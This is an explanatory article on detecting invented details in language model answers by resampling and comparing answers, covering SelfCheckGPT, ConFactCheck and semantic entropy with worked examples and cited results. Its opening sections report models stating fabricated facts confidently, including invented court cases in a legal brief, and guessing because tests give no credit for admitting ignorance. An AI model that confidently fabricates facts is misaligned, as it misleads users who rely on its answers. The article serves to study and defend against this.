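# Detecting invented details about entities in language model answers by repeated sampling and self-checking

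## Why invented details change between answers and known facts repeat

A language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly predicting which word is likely to come next. It learns to do this from an enormous body of existing text, and chat assistants such as ChatGPT run on such models. Their answers are often right, but they can also be fluent and baseless, such as a life story for a person who never lived. Most researchers call such output hallucination, a word now used for nearly every kind of error. Fabrication is a narrower term for a detail that a model states as fact without having learned it. An entity is the particular thing that the detail concerns, such as a person, place, event, book or paper. Some of the entities that people ask about do not exist.

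A US judge sanctioned two New York lawyers over a brief containing court cases that ChatGPT had made up, as Agrawal, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) recall in *Do Language Models Know When They're Hallucinating References?*. Fabrication rates vary widely between models. In *PhantomBench*, Jung and Gonen (2026) asked models for the dates of 1,200 invented events, works and places. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, gave an answer instead of declining in 1.3% of cases, compared with 77% for Google's Gemma 3 12B and 33% for its larger Gemini 2.5 Pro. They note that web search often helps current chat products decline, but many deployments cannot search.

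A reader who knows nothing about the subject can still catch many fabrications by asking the same question again. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the model DeepSeek-V3 three times for Adam Tauman Kalai's birthday, with the instruction to answer only if the date was known. It answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all wrong, since Kalai, the first author, was born in autumn. A model that has learned a birthday well tends to give the same date each time, and a family of detection methods uses this difference between repeated and changing answers.

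### How a model draws an answer

A model handles text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, often three or four characters long. Given the text so far, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The program then picks one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats until the answer is complete. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed given the tokens before it. An answer drawn this way is called a sample, and two samples for the same question can differ because the random picks differ. The seed is the number used to start the random picks.

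Temperature controls how random each word choice is. At temperature T, the program raises every probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to one. For example, three candidate words might have probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10% at temperature 1. At 0.5 these become about 78%, 20% and 2%, and at 2 about 47%, 33% and 19%. As the temperature approaches zero, the program always picks the most likely word, so repeated answers are nearly identical whether or not the model has learned anything about the subject.

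Sampling methods therefore use two temperatures, a low one for the answer being checked and a higher one for the samples compared with it. *SelfCheckGPT* (Manakul, Liusie and Gales, 2023) used temperature 0 for the answer and 1 for twenty comparison samples. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) used 0.1 and 1. Each repetition also needs a fresh session, because the probabilities depend on all the preceding text, and an earlier answer in the same conversation would influence the next.

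### What training does to the probabilities

Manakul and colleagues illustrate the effect of training with two unfinished sentences. After "Lionel Messi is a", a model whose training text often mentioned the footballer puts most of its probability on "footballer" and almost none on "carpenter". After "John Smith is a", the name doesn't identify a particular man, so the probability is spread roughly evenly across many professions. The word the model then samples is likely to be false of the John Smith the user meant.

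Models tend to answer more accurately about facts that appear often in their training text. *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (2022) counted the training documents that mention both the subject of a question and its answer, and found correlational and causal links between that count and the model's accuracy. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) found the same dependence on frequency across languages, beginning early in training. Kalai and colleagues' analysis predicts that if a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, a model will get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong after pretraining. Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model cannot work one out from the others.

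An invented name is an extreme case because no documents mention it, though parts of the name may still be familiar. The model has learned from training what conference names look like and roughly when conferences tend to be founded, so dozens of years are plausible and none stands out. Models still answer when they lack the information. Kalai and colleagues argue that most of the tests developers use to judge models give no credit for "I don't know", so models score better by guessing.

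Suppose a user asks when the conference "Methods in Intelligent Human" first took place. Jung and Gonen made up this name by joining a pattern common in conference names ("Methods in") to a rarer phrase from the same category ("Intelligent Human"). They searched a collection of more than 2.3 trillion tokens for each name they made up and kept only those without a match. This is good evidence that the conference doesn't exist, but not proof, because the collection stops in 2023 and could have missed a small event. The example below compares it with a real conference they also mention, Computational Methods in Systems Biology. The answers were written for illustration, not produced by a model.

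| Attempt | Methods in Intelligent Human (invented) | Computational Methods in Systems Biology (real) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | It first took place in 2004. | It first took place in 2003. |
| 2 | The first meeting was in 1998, in Vienna. | The series began in 2003. |
| 3 | The conference started in 2011. | 2003. |

Sampling an answer three times can help distinguish a known date from an invented one. If the model picks at random among twenty equally likely years, all three samples agree once in 400 tries. If it has learned the date and gives it 97% probability, they agree about 91% of the time. The method is weaker when an invented name happens to suggest a particular year. If that year has half the probability and ten other years share the rest equally, all three samples agree on it about one time in eight. Lowering the temperature to 0.5 raises this to three times in four, although the model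 has learned nothing more.

Real samples show the same contrast. Farquhar and colleagues asked LLaMA 2 Chat 70B which country has fado as its national music, and every sample they print gives Portugal. When they asked what the protein STARD10 does, the model linked it to the cell's internal skeleton in one sample, to the pairing of chromosomes in another and to the breakdown of fats in a third. STARD10 is a real protein that carries fats. Changing answers can therefore mean that the model has learned little about a real thing, and a user cannot tell from the changes alone that the thing is imaginary. Jung and Gonen found a similar overlap in refusals. Across 64 combinations of model, question type and dataset, the rate at which models declined to answer about invented concepts correlated more strongly with the rate for rare real concepts (0.76) than with the rate for common ones (0.32).

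The detection methods assume that a model repeats facts it has learned and changes details it has invented. Manakul and colleagues describe each as likely. A self-consistency check is any method that compares several samples from one model and treats disagreement as a warning. It can detect varying fabrications, which change between samples, but not consistent fabrications, which stay the same or nearly the same.

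### Whether an answer is true, grounded or repeated

A user who asks for a date wants to know whether the answer is true, but a self-consistency check measures only whether the answer repeats. Repetition suggests that the answer is grounded, meaning that it is based on something in the model's training text, and groundedness in turn suggests that the answer is true, but either inference can fail.

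Agrawal and colleagues illustrate the difference between groundedness and truth with the false claim that people use 10% of their brains. If the training text presents the claim as fact, a model that states it is grounded but wrong. The model will probably also give the same answer each time it is sampled, because a widespread misconception concentrates probability just as a widespread fact does. By the definition above, the claim is not a fabrication, since the model learned it. They also consider the reverse case, in which a model makes up a paper title that happens to belong to a real paper. Such a title is true but ungrounded, as a lucky guess at a birthday would be, and they found these titles to be quite rare.

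How consistently a model gives an answer also doesn't always match whether the answer is true. Farquhar and colleagues describe a model asked for the target of the cancer drug Sotorasib, which is a mutant protein called KRAS G12C. With identical instructions, the model answered KRAS G12C on some samples and KRAS G12D on others. A self-consistency check would rightly flag even the correct answer, because the next user might get the wrong one. Models also sometimes repeat a false answer. If all three answers about Methods in Intelligent Human gave 2010, the check would find perfect agreement on a false date that nothing in training supported.

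People outside the developer usually cannot test groundedness directly because the training text is not public. Agrawal and colleagues treated a title as grounded if an exact web search found it, and Jung and Gonen's corpus search is a similar substitute. These methods work much better for names and titles, which people write in a fixed form, than for looser claims.

### Two meanings of confabulation

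The literature also uses the word "confabulation", in conflicting senses. Farquhar and colleagues use it for claims that are both wrong and arbitrary, meaning that they depend on irrelevant details such as the random seed. They exclude errors that a model repeats because its training data were mistaken, lies told in pursuit of a reward, and systematic failures of reasoning. A blog post from their Oxford research group, OATML's *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, describes a simple check, which is to ask the same question again with a different seed and see whether the answer changes.

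In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) ask a model the same question in several equivalent phrasings, with varied instructions and sampling settings. They call an error a confabulation only if the model answers confidently and wrongly every time, even when the wrong answers differ. If any variant produces the right answer, they call the error a semantic illusion, because the model could have answered correctly. They count answers that admit doubt separately, as expressed uncertainty. Yarin Gal co-wrote both papers, so the change in meaning does not come from rival schools.

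| Error | Confabulation for Farquhar and colleagues? | Confabulation for Kim and colleagues? |
|---|---|---|
| The invented conference gets a new date each time, and no rephrasing helps | Yes | Yes |
| The invented conference gets the same date each time, and no rephrasing helps | No | Yes |
| The model names the wrong Sotorasib target, but another sample is right | Yes | No, a semantic illusion |

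The first two rows slightly extend Kim and colleagues' test, which they ran on questions that have answers. For a nonexistent conference, the correct response is that no such conference exists, and if some rephrasing of the question produced that response, the error would be reclassified as a semantic illusion. A result about "confabulations" can therefore concern quite different errors depending on the paper, and a method that detects them in the first sense may fail to detect them in the second.

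### Scoring a detector

Most detectors give each answer a suspicion score, such as the share of fresh samples that disagree with it. The usual measure of how well the scores work is AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the chance that a randomly chosen fabrication has a higher score than a randomly chosen true answer. An AUROC of 1 means that every fabrication scores higher than every true answer, and random guessing gives 0.5.

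Four made-up answers are enough to work it out by hand:

| Answer | Share of fresh samples that disagree |
|---|---|
| Date for Methods in Intelligent Human (fabrication) | 0.9 |
| Date for a second invented conference (fabrication) | 0.4 |
| Date for an obscure real workshop (true) | 0.5 |
| Date for a well-known real conference (true) | 0.1 |

Two fabrications and two true answers make four pairs, each with one fabrication and one true answer. The first fabrication ranks above both true answers. The second ranks above the well-known conference but below the obscure workshop. The fabrication ranks higher in three of the four pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. A tied pair would count as half.

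AUROC measures how well a score ranks answers and does not set a cut-off. If the user distrusts everything above 0.3, the detector catches both fabrications but also falsely flags the true date of the workshop. With a cut-off of 0.6, it raises no false alarm but misses one fabrication. Farquhar and colleagues measure how well a score separates wrong answers from right ones, so errors that the model repeats count against their method. Agrawal and colleagues measure how well a score separates invented references from real ones, so the same AUROC would not mean the same thing in the two papers.

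### What a detector can see

Methods differ in how much access to the model they need. A black-box method reads only the text the model returns, which is all an ordinary user of a chat service gets. A grey-box method, in Manakul and colleagues' terms, also needs the probability of each token, which lets it detect a flat distribution like the one after "John Smith is a" from a single answer. A white-box method reads the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes to produce each word. Farquhar and colleagues trained one such detector for comparison, which required questions whose answers had already been marked right or wrong.

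Companies do not always release the probabilities. GPT-4's were unavailable when Farquhar and colleagues ran their experiments, so they wrote a variant of their method that only counts how many samples share each meaning. Manakul and colleagues tried using the probabilities of a different, openly available model instead, and this worked noticeably worse than using the original model's own.

Comparing repeated answers lets a user roughly estimate, from text alone, probabilities that the user cannot see. The comparison still depends on the randomness of the sampling, which the user cannot always control. According to the documentation of OpenRouter, a service that resells access to many companies' models, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 ignores any temperature the user sets. Someone checking that model can ask the question ten times, but cannot set the temperature to 1, as Manakul, Farquhar and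 their colleagues did for their comparison samples.

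## Comparing an answer with fresh samples, sentence by sentence

Biographies are harder to compare than dates, because two samples about the same person rarely use the same words, and one paragraph often mixes details the model has learned with details it has made up. SelfCheckGPT (Manakul et al., 2023) compares each sentence of an answer with each of several samples. It needs only the text of the answers and no database of facts.

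### The procedure

1. Ask the question once at temperature 0 and keep the result as the main answer.
2. Ask the same question again in fresh sessions at temperature 1. Manakul and colleagues drew 20 samples.
3. Compare every sentence of the main answer with every sample. Record a number near 0 if the sample supports the sentence and near 1 if it does not.
4. Average these numbers over the samples to get the sentence's score.
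5. Average the sentence scores to get a score for the whole passage.

Only the main answer gets a score. The samples serve as evidence, so a false detail that appears in a sample but not in the main answer just adds noise.

### Five ways to score a sentence

Manakul and colleagues tried five ways of doing the third step, the comparison. All five require generating the extra samples, but they differ in how much computation the comparison adds.

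**Prompting a model.** A language model reads one sample and one sentence and answers the question "Is the sentence supported by the context above?" A yes counts as 0, a no as 1 and anything else as 0.5. Each pair of sentence and sample takes one model call, so the experiment's 1,908 sentences, with 20 samples each, required 38,160 calls, at an estimated cost of $200 with GPT-3 or $20 with ChatGPT at 2023 prices. Weaker models of the time could not perform this check.

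**Entailment.** A natural language inference (NLI) classifier predicts whether one text implies another, contradicts it or does neither. Here the input is the sample followed by the sentence, and the score is the predicted probability of a contradiction. The classifier is far smaller than a chat model, so this variant takes much less compute than prompting.

In the question-answering variant, one model writes multiple-choice questions about the sentence. A second model answers each question twice, first from the main answer and then from a sample. The score rises with the share of questions on which the two choices differ. A third model judges whether a text contains enough information to answer the questions.

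**Text similarity.** BERTScore measures how close two sentences are in meaning. It is used to find the sentence in each sample that is most similar to the one being tested. The tested sentence's score is 1 minus the average similarity of these matches. This method needs one medium-sized model and no prompts.

The n-gram variant counts how often each word, or sequence of words, occurs in the samples and the main answer together. Its best version counts single words and scores a sentence by its rarest word, taking the negative logarithm of that word's share of the total. If the texts contain 100 words and "1903" occurs once, the score is −ln(1/100), or about 4.6. A word that occurs six times scores about 2.8. This variant needs the least computation because it only counts words, but an unusual word in a true sentence scores as high as an invented date. Its scores also have no upper limit, unlike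 those of the other four variants.

### A worked example

Suppose a user asks about "the German astronomer Tobias Varnholt", a man invented for this example. The main answer has three sentences:

- Tobias Varnholt was a German astronomer.
- He worked at the Heidelberg observatory.
- He discovered a comet in 1903.

Five samples, also written for illustration, read as follows:

1. Varnholt was a German astronomer at the Heidelberg observatory who catalogued double stars.
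2. The German astronomer Tobias Varnholt worked at the Heidelberg observatory and found his only comet in 1911.
3. Varnholt was a German astronomer who taught in Göttingen and studied sunspots.
4. Tobias Varnholt, a German astronomer, drew maps of the Moon at the Heidelberg observatory.
5. Varnholt was a German astronomer in Potsdam who measured the distances of stars.

With the prompting variant, a careful judge would give these answers:

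| Sentence | Sample 1 | Sample 2 | Sample 3 | Sample 4 | Sample 5 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German astronomer | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | 0.0 |
| Heidelberg observatory | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No | 0.4 |
| Comet in 1903 | No | No | No | No | No | 1.0 |

The passage score is the average of the three, about 0.47. With a cut-off of 0.5 for sentences, the check flags only the comet.

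All three sentences are false because the man never existed. The first gets full support because every sample copied it from the user's question. A careful user would leave such descriptions out of the question. The second gets partial support because Heidelberg is a plausible place for a German astronomer to work, so the model often guesses it.

### The test on GPT-3 biographies

Manakul and colleagues tested the five variants on text by GPT-3 (text-davinci-003). They chose 238 subjects from WikiBio, a collection of opening paragraphs from Wikipedia, mostly biographies. To avoid very obscure people, they drew at random from only the longest fifth of the articles. GPT-3 then wrote a Wikipedia-style passage on each subject, for a total of 1,908 sentences.

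People then labelled every sentence, marking 761 (39.9%) as major inaccurate, meaning wholly made up and unrelated to the subject. Another 631 (33.1%) were minor inaccurate, meaning partly wrong but on topic, and 516 (27.0%) were accurate. Two people labelled 201 of the sentences, and where they disagreed, the harsher label was used. Their agreement on whether a sentence was accurate or inaccurate was substantial (a Cohen's kappa of 0.75, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect), but lower across all three labels (0.60).

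The sentence scores use AUC-PR, the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarises precision across all levels of recall. Precision is the share of flagged sentences that belong to the target class, and recall is the share of target-class sentences that are flagged. Guessing scores the percentage of sentences in the target class, which is 73 for inaccurate sentences and 27 for accurate ones, whereas with AUROC it scores 50.

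A harder task was to find the "major inaccurate" sentences after removing 32 biographies that GPT-3 had fabricated throughout. The last column gives the Pearson correlation, times 100, between the passage scores and the average human label for each passage.

| Method | Inaccurate sentences | Accurate sentences | Major errors, harder task | Whole passages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 73.0 | 27.0 | 29.7 | – |
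| GPT-3's probabilities, average | 83.2 | 54.0 | 38.9 | 57.0 |
| GPT-3's probabilities, least likely word | 87.5 | 50.5 | 35.9 | 57.8 |
| Text similarity | 82.0 | 44.2 | 46.0 | 58.2 |
| Question answering | 84.3 | 48.1 | 40.1 | 61.1 |
| Word counts | 85.6 | 58.5 | 41.0 | 64.7 |
| Entailment | 92.5 | 66.1 | 45.2 | 74.1 |
| Prompting ChatGPT | 93.4 | 67.1 | 53.2 | 78.3 |

Prompting and entailment clearly beat the baselines that use GPT-3's own word probabilities. Text similarity and question answering did worse than the better of the two probability baselines at finding either inaccurate or accurate sentences. Entailment came close enough to prompting that Manakul and colleagues suggest it as the most practical choice.

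They also replaced the 20 samples with the real Wikipedia paragraph. With prompting, the correlation rose from 78.3 to 85.9, and the score on the harder task rose from 53.2 to 65.3. The samples therefore provided much of the benefit of a trusted reference, but less so when true and false sentences were mixed together.

These results are from 2023, on an old model that got nearly three in four sentences wrong. Precision falls when fabrications are rarer, so a user shouldn't expect the same figures from a current model. The subjects were also all real, and almost all were people, so the experiment did not test names of nonexistent people.

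### What newer checking models changed

Muhammed, Tuccari and colleagues (2026), in *SelfCheck-Eval*, repeated the prompting variant on the same GPT-3 biographies with newer models as the judge. GPT-4o scored 74.1 on accurate sentences, up from ChatGPT's 67.1, but its correlation for whole passages was no better (77.5 against 78.3). Meta's Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, a small model that anyone can download, scored 70.7 on accurate sentences. In 2023, Manakul and colleagues had found that the first LLaMA could not judge support this way. A user can now run the best variant without paying for a large commercial model.

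The same paper includes a test on mathematics. GPT-4o wrote five solutions to each of 998 problems from a US mathematics competition, and the checks scored one solution against the others. Only 137 of the scored solutions were fully correct, so guessing would score 86 for finding inaccurate solutions and 14 for finding accurate ones. The methods scored 85 to 96 for finding inaccurate solutions. The word-count variant did no better than guessing, at 85.7 and 14.9. Muhammed and colleagues conclude that the methods fail to recognise right solutions but still catch wrong ones well, and the second claim is too generous.

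Prompting did better than guessing, scoring 95.7 and 57.0 with GPT-3.5 as judge, but with GPT-4o the score for accurate solutions was only 24.3. A likely reason is that most samples were wrong. When a model usually fails at a problem, a correct solution disagrees with most of the samples and looks like a fabrication.

### Checking only the key facts

Twenty samples for every question is a lot of text to generate. *Consistency Is the Key* (Gupta, Panicker and colleagues, 2025) avoids this by asking about particular details. Its method, ConFactCheck, first runs a program that marks names, dates and numbers in each sentence. A small model then turns each of these key facts into a question that the fact would answer. For the third sentence about Varnholt, one question might be "In what year did Varnholt discover a comet?" The language model answers at low temperature, and GPT-4.1-mini judges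 whether the new answer matches the original.

Facts that match go through a second test, because a match at low temperature may mean little. ConFactCheck uses a statistical test to compare the probabilities of the five most likely tokens at each fact with an even spread. If the test finds no significant difference, the method marks the fact as fabricated despite the match. A sentence's score is the average over its facts. The second test raised AUC-PR by as much as 18% (from 0.56 to 0.66 on one set of questions with Llama 3.1), but by only 1% on another with Alibaba's Qwen 2.5.

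On short trivia questions, ConFactCheck needed 3.8 calls on average, compared with 20 for SelfCheckGPT with prompting, and took 9.5 seconds instead of 13.4 with Llama 3.1. It was more accurate in three of the six combinations of model and question set, less accurate in two and equal in one. On the GPT-3 biographies it scored 0.86 with Llama 3.1 and 0.85 with Qwen 2.5, below prompting at 0.92 and 0.90. The model answering the questions had not written the biographies, so part of the mismatch between its answers and the text may reflect a difference between the two models' knowledge.

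Choosing the facts carefully mattered little. When Gupta and colleagues asked about randomly chosen words instead of names and dates, the scores changed by 0.02 or less. The second test's drawback is that it needs token probabilities. If a service doesn't provide them, Gupta and colleagues suggest passing the text to an open model, but that measures what the open model has learned.

### Reusing computation between samples

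*Decoding Memories* (Gao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reduces the computation needed to generate repeated samples. With Llama 2, more than 70% of pairs of answers to the same question began with the same words, and these shared openings made up more than a quarter of all the words. The probabilities for the next token depend only on the text so far, so a program can store them for one sample and reuse them for later ones, running the model only from the point where a new sample differs from every stored one.

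This first step does not change the output, since the program still picks each token at random from the same probabilities. Two further steps do change it. When a stored token has a probability above 0.8, the program takes it without sampling. The program also lowers the temperature for words that seem to repeat the question, such as "the capital of Brazil is", so that the samples share more text.

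Together the three steps made sampling 1.9 to 2.8 times as fast across eight combinations of model and question set. Most of the saving came from the harmless step. For Llama 2, that step let the program skip 56.9% of the model's computations, and all three together let it skip 66.8%.

Average AUROC across seven detection methods barely changed. Gao and colleagues put the largest loss in any single case at 2.9%, but in their own results SelfCheckGPT fell further, from 65.1 to 60.1, on one question set with the model Mistral 7B. A cautious user could run the first step alone. The technique needs extra memory for the stored samples, and it works only for someone who runs the model, since a customer of a chat service cannot access its stored computations.

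### How many samples

The benefit of drawing more samples shrinks quickly. With ChatGPT as judge, Manakul and colleagues got a passage correlation of 76.5 from four samples and 78.3 from twenty. The word-count variant needed the most samples to level off, as one would expect from a method that only counts words. *Enhancing Hallucination Detection via Future Context* (2025) found that extra samples improved detection for Llama 3.1 but did very little for Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5.

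Scores from few samples are coarse. With five yes-or-no judgements, the score has only six possible values, and one unlucky sample changes it by 0.2. This matters most when a single decision depends on the score. *Do I Really Know?* (2026) describes a method in which the model draws one answer at temperature 0 and several more at temperature 1. It returns the first answer only if at least half of the others support it, and otherwise declines to answer.

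Under this rule, a fabrication that recurs in 30% of samples gets through about 35% of the time with four samples and about 5% with twenty. If it recurs in 70% of samples, the same increase raises its chance of getting through from 92% to 98%. More samples give a more precise estimate of how often the model repeats a claim, which doesn't help when it repeats a false claim most of the time. *SAC3* (2023) states more generally that self-consistency is neither necessary nor sufficient for a statement to be true.

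For most purposes, five samples are a sensible start. Going to twenty makes sense when the first scores fall near the cut-off.

### What temperature

Very low temperatures make invented details hard to detect, and very high ones make samples vary even on well-known facts. The evidence shows no single best temperature between these extremes. *Small Updates, Big Doubts* (2026) reports that SelfCheckGPT, tested on trivia questions with Llama 3.2 3B, had an AUROC of 0.842 at temperature 0.6, 0.862 at 0.8 and 0.874 at 1.0. After one kind of further training, though, detection on the same model was best at 0.8.

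*From Tokens to Semantics* (2026) tested a wider range of temperatures, from 0.3 to 1.2. At higher temperatures, the samples were generally less likely to all share one meaning, but detection did not consistently improve because some of the added variety was unrelated to fabrication. The best temperature differed between question sets. Temperature 1, which Manakul and colleagues used, is a reasonable default, and anyone with answers already marked right or wrong can test two or three values on them.

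### Whole sentences or single claims

Suppose the main answer had combined two details in one sentence: "Varnholt, who worked at the Heidelberg observatory, discovered a comet in 1903." No sample supports the whole sentence, so it scores 1.0, and the user cannot see that the two halves would have scored 0.4 and 1.0 separately. Manakul and colleagues list this as a limitation of their method.

In *FactSelfCheck*, Sawczyn, Binkowski and colleagues (2025) split the text into three-part facts, such as (Robert Smith, member of, The Cure). One version scores each fact by the share of samples that lack it. In others, a language model judges whether each sample supports the fact. To compare their method with SelfCheckGPT, they turned fact scores into sentence scores, using either the average or the worst fact score in each sentence. By this measure, their method did about as well as the leading sampling-based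 methods.

Checking facts instead of sentences helped when a model used the flags to correct the text. A list of suspect facts raised the factual content by 35.5% over a baseline, whereas a list of suspect sentences raised it by 10.6%. Sawczyn and colleagues extracted 5,488 facts from the GPT-3 biographies, nearly three per sentence, so checking each fact takes almost three times as many judgements as checking each sentence, plus the prompts that extract the facts. The extra model calls are worthwhile when someone intends to repair the text, but checking sentences is enough to decide whether to trust a short answer.

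### When silence looks like disagreement

In the worked example, all five samples counted against the sentence about the 1903 comet, but only the second contradicted it. The other four didn't mention comets. If Varnholt and the comet had been real, four short samples could easily have left the comet out, and the true sentence would have received nearly the same score.

The samples can also seem to disagree when they only cover different things. In sample 1, Varnholt catalogues double stars, and in sample 3 he studies sunspots, but one man could have done both. *HalluScan* (2026), a comparison of detection methods, measures agreement between two answers as the number of claims they share divided by the total number of distinct claims across the two. Samples 1 and 3 contain five distinct claims and share one, that Varnholt was a German astronomer, so their agreement is 0.2, even though none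 of their claims contradict each other.

The way the entailment variant calculates its score makes the problem hard to see. The classifier gives probabilities for entailment, contradiction and neither, but Manakul and colleagues drop the probability for neither and rescale the other two. If the classifier gives 0.02 to entailment, 0.08 to contradiction and 0.90 to neither, the score is 0.08 divided by 0.10, or 0.8. A sample that almost certainly has no bearing on the sentence thus counts as strong evidence against it. If the two small probabilities were swapped, the score would be 0.2.

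A detail's absence from a sample is some evidence against it, because a model that has learned a person's main achievement will usually mention it. The prompting variant scored best on the biographies even though it counts every omission as a lack of support. False alarms are most likely for minor true details in long answers. The question-answering variant reduces this risk by giving less weight to samples that do not contain an answer to the question. With a prompted judge, a user can get a similar effect by allowing a third reply, "not mentioned", and counting only the samples that address the point, although in the Varnholt example that would leave only one sample.

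A narrower question makes the samples easier to compare, because each one has to address the same point. The judge in *Do I Really Know?* checks only whether two answers name the same person, place or other thing that the question asks for. The wording of the question matters a great deal. Gupta and colleagues report that their question generator sometimes produced "Who was the building named after?" without identifying the building. A model's answers to that question may vary for reasons unrelated to what it knows. A question can also contain a detail that needs checking. "In what year did Varnholt discover a comet?" includes the claim that he discovered one, so comparing the answers can expose an invented year but not an invented discovery.

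## Measuring disagreement in meaning with semantic entropy

Even when the question is narrow, sampled answers have to be compared to see which ones agree. Farquhar and colleagues do this with semantic entropy, which measures how much several sampled answers differ in meaning. It is zero when all the answers mean the same thing, and it grows as they split into more groups of similar size. SelfCheckGPT scores each sentence of one chosen answer, whereas semantic entropy gives the question a single score that indicates how likely the model is to answer differently next time.

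### Why different wordings mislead

Entropy measures how unpredictable an outcome is. A coin that always lands heads has an entropy of 0, and a fair coin has an entropy of 0.69. A language model can give the same answer in different words, so the simplest method, which counts each distinct wording as a separate outcome, measures variation in wording as well as in meaning.

Suppose ten samples all give 2003 as the year the real conference Computational Methods in Systems Biology began, but in different words, such as "2003", "It began in 2003" and "The first meeting was in 2003". As strings, these are ten different outcomes with an entropy of 2.30, the maximum for ten answers. Ten different made-up dates for Methods in Intelligent Human would also score 2.30. *LLMs as Implicit Imputers* (2026), which computes entropy over answer strings, warns that the result may overstate the spread for models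 that paraphrase a lot.

The model's word probabilities alone do not separate differences in wording from differences in meaning. If the model divides its probability evenly among four ways of writing 2003, the entropy over wordings is 1.39, although all four give the same date. Farquhar and colleagues call this measure naive entropy and use it as a baseline.

### Grouping the answers and computing the score

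The basic procedure has four steps:

1. Sample about ten answers to the same question in fresh sessions at temperature 1.
2. Sort the answers into groups that mean the same thing.
3. Divide the size of each group by the total number of answers to get its share, p.
4. Compute H = −Σ p ln p, where the sum runs over the groups and ln is the natural logarithm.

The second step groups two answers together only if each entails, or implies, the other. "The capital of France is Paris" and "Paris is the capital of France" pass this test. The check has to include the question, because the one-word answer "Paris" implies nothing without it.

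A program takes the answers one at a time and compares each with the first member of every existing group. If it finds a match, it adds the answer to that group; otherwise it starts a new one. Ten answers need 9 comparisons if they all match and 45 if they all differ, and each comparison tests entailment in both directions. Farquhar and colleagues tried a small entailment classifier and several chat models, and for single-sentence answers they chose GPT-3.5, which agreed well with human judgements. In a blog post about their paper, they estimate that the whole method takes roughly ten times as much computation as simply answering the question.

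Suppose ten samples about the invented conference Methods in Intelligent Human give these years:

| Year | Answers | p | −p ln p |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2004 | 4 | 0.4 | 0.37 |
| 1998 | 3 | 0.3 | 0.36 |
| 2007 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.23 |
| 2011 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.23 |
| 2015 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.23 |
| **Total** | **10** | **1** | **1.42** |

A score of 1.42 is about what four equally likely years would give. For the real conference, all ten answers fall into one group, so p is 1, its logarithm is 0, and the score is 0 however much the wording varies.

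Scores from different papers are often not comparable, because the choice of logarithm changes the scale. *Hallucination Filtering in Radiology Vision-Language Models Using Discrete Semantic Entropy* (2025) uses base 10 and fifteen answers, so its scores cannot exceed 1.18. Mudgal (2026), in *Can Small Language Models Know What They Don't Know?*, uses base 2 and five answers, for a maximum of 2.32. The example above would score 0.62 in base 10 and 2.05 in base 2. Cut-offs therefore depend on the base too. The radiology paper tests cut-offs of 0.3 and 0.6. Ten answers that split seven to three score 0.27 in base 10 but 0.61 with natural logarithms, so the 0.6 cut-off would flag them only if the scores used natural logarithms.

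### Word probabilities or simple counts

The procedure above is the discrete version of semantic entropy, and it uses only the text of the answers. The standard version adds up the model's probabilities for the answers in each group, instead of counting the answers, and then rescales the totals to sum to one.

Kunitomo-Jacquin, Marrese-Taylor and colleagues (2026), in *Evidential Semantic Entropy for LLM Uncertainty Quantification*, give an example with made-up probabilities. A model is asked whose coronation William Walton wrote the march "Crown Imperial" for, and five answers are sampled. "george vi" has a probability of 0.4, and "george VI", "queen elizabeth ii", "queen elizabeth" and "edward viii" have 0.1 each. The two spellings of George VI form one group with a probability of 0.5, and each of the other three answers is its own group. The five probabilities add up to 0.8, so dividing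 by 0.8 gives the George VI group a share of 0.625 and each of the others 0.125. The standard version of semantic entropy is then 1.07. The discrete version instead counts answers, two out of five for George VI and one out of five for each of the others, and gives 1.33.

The gap arises because five samples are a rough guide to the model's probabilities, and it shrinks as the number of samples grows. In practice the two versions detect errors about equally well. *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* (Li and Du, 2026) compared them on four open models with ten samples per question. The standard version's average AUROC was higher on each model, but by less than 0.7 points out of 100.

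The standard version is also sensitive to answer length. Each extra token multiplies an answer's probability by a number below one, so a long answer gets a low probability even when each of its tokens is likely. Farquhar and colleagues correct for this by averaging the logarithms of the token probabilities instead of adding them. They admit the correction has little theoretical justification, though it has worked in practice.

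Counting also has a weakness, because ten answers can contain at most ten meanings. A model that chose evenly among a hundred dates would have a true entropy of 4.61, but the discrete score from ten answers could not exceed 2.30. McCabe, Melamed and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification*, confirmed that the discrete version usually scores too low at ordinary sample sizes, compared with the standard version computed from 100 samples.

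McCabe and colleagues borrowed a correction from ecology, where researchers estimate how many species a survey has missed. If n answers fall into k groups and f of those groups contain a single answer, the estimated number of meanings is kn/(n − f). For the invented conference, that is 5 × 10 / (10 − 3), or about 7, so the model could probably give about two more years that did not come up. The formula divides by zero when every answer is different, so they use another estimate in that case. Their corrected entropy was closer to the yardstick for every combination of five models and four question sets.

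### When the grouping goes wrong

Farquhar and colleagues describe a case where semantic entropy fails. They asked LLaMA 2 Chat 70B when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service. Of the three samples they print, one gives 1998 and two give 1 October 1998. The full date entails the year, but the year does not entail the full date, so the program put them in separate groups and treated the model as uncertain. Those three samples would have a semantic entropy of 0.64. Asking "In what year" would have avoided the problem.

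The grouping can also merge answers that should be separate. For a question about which part of the body encephalitis inflames, the program treated "brain" and "central nervous system" as the same answer. Such a mistake makes the score too low, so a fabrication could pass as a stable fact. The blog post recommends checking some real examples before relying on the method, though it reports that models generally find it easier to judge shared meaning than to answer the original question.

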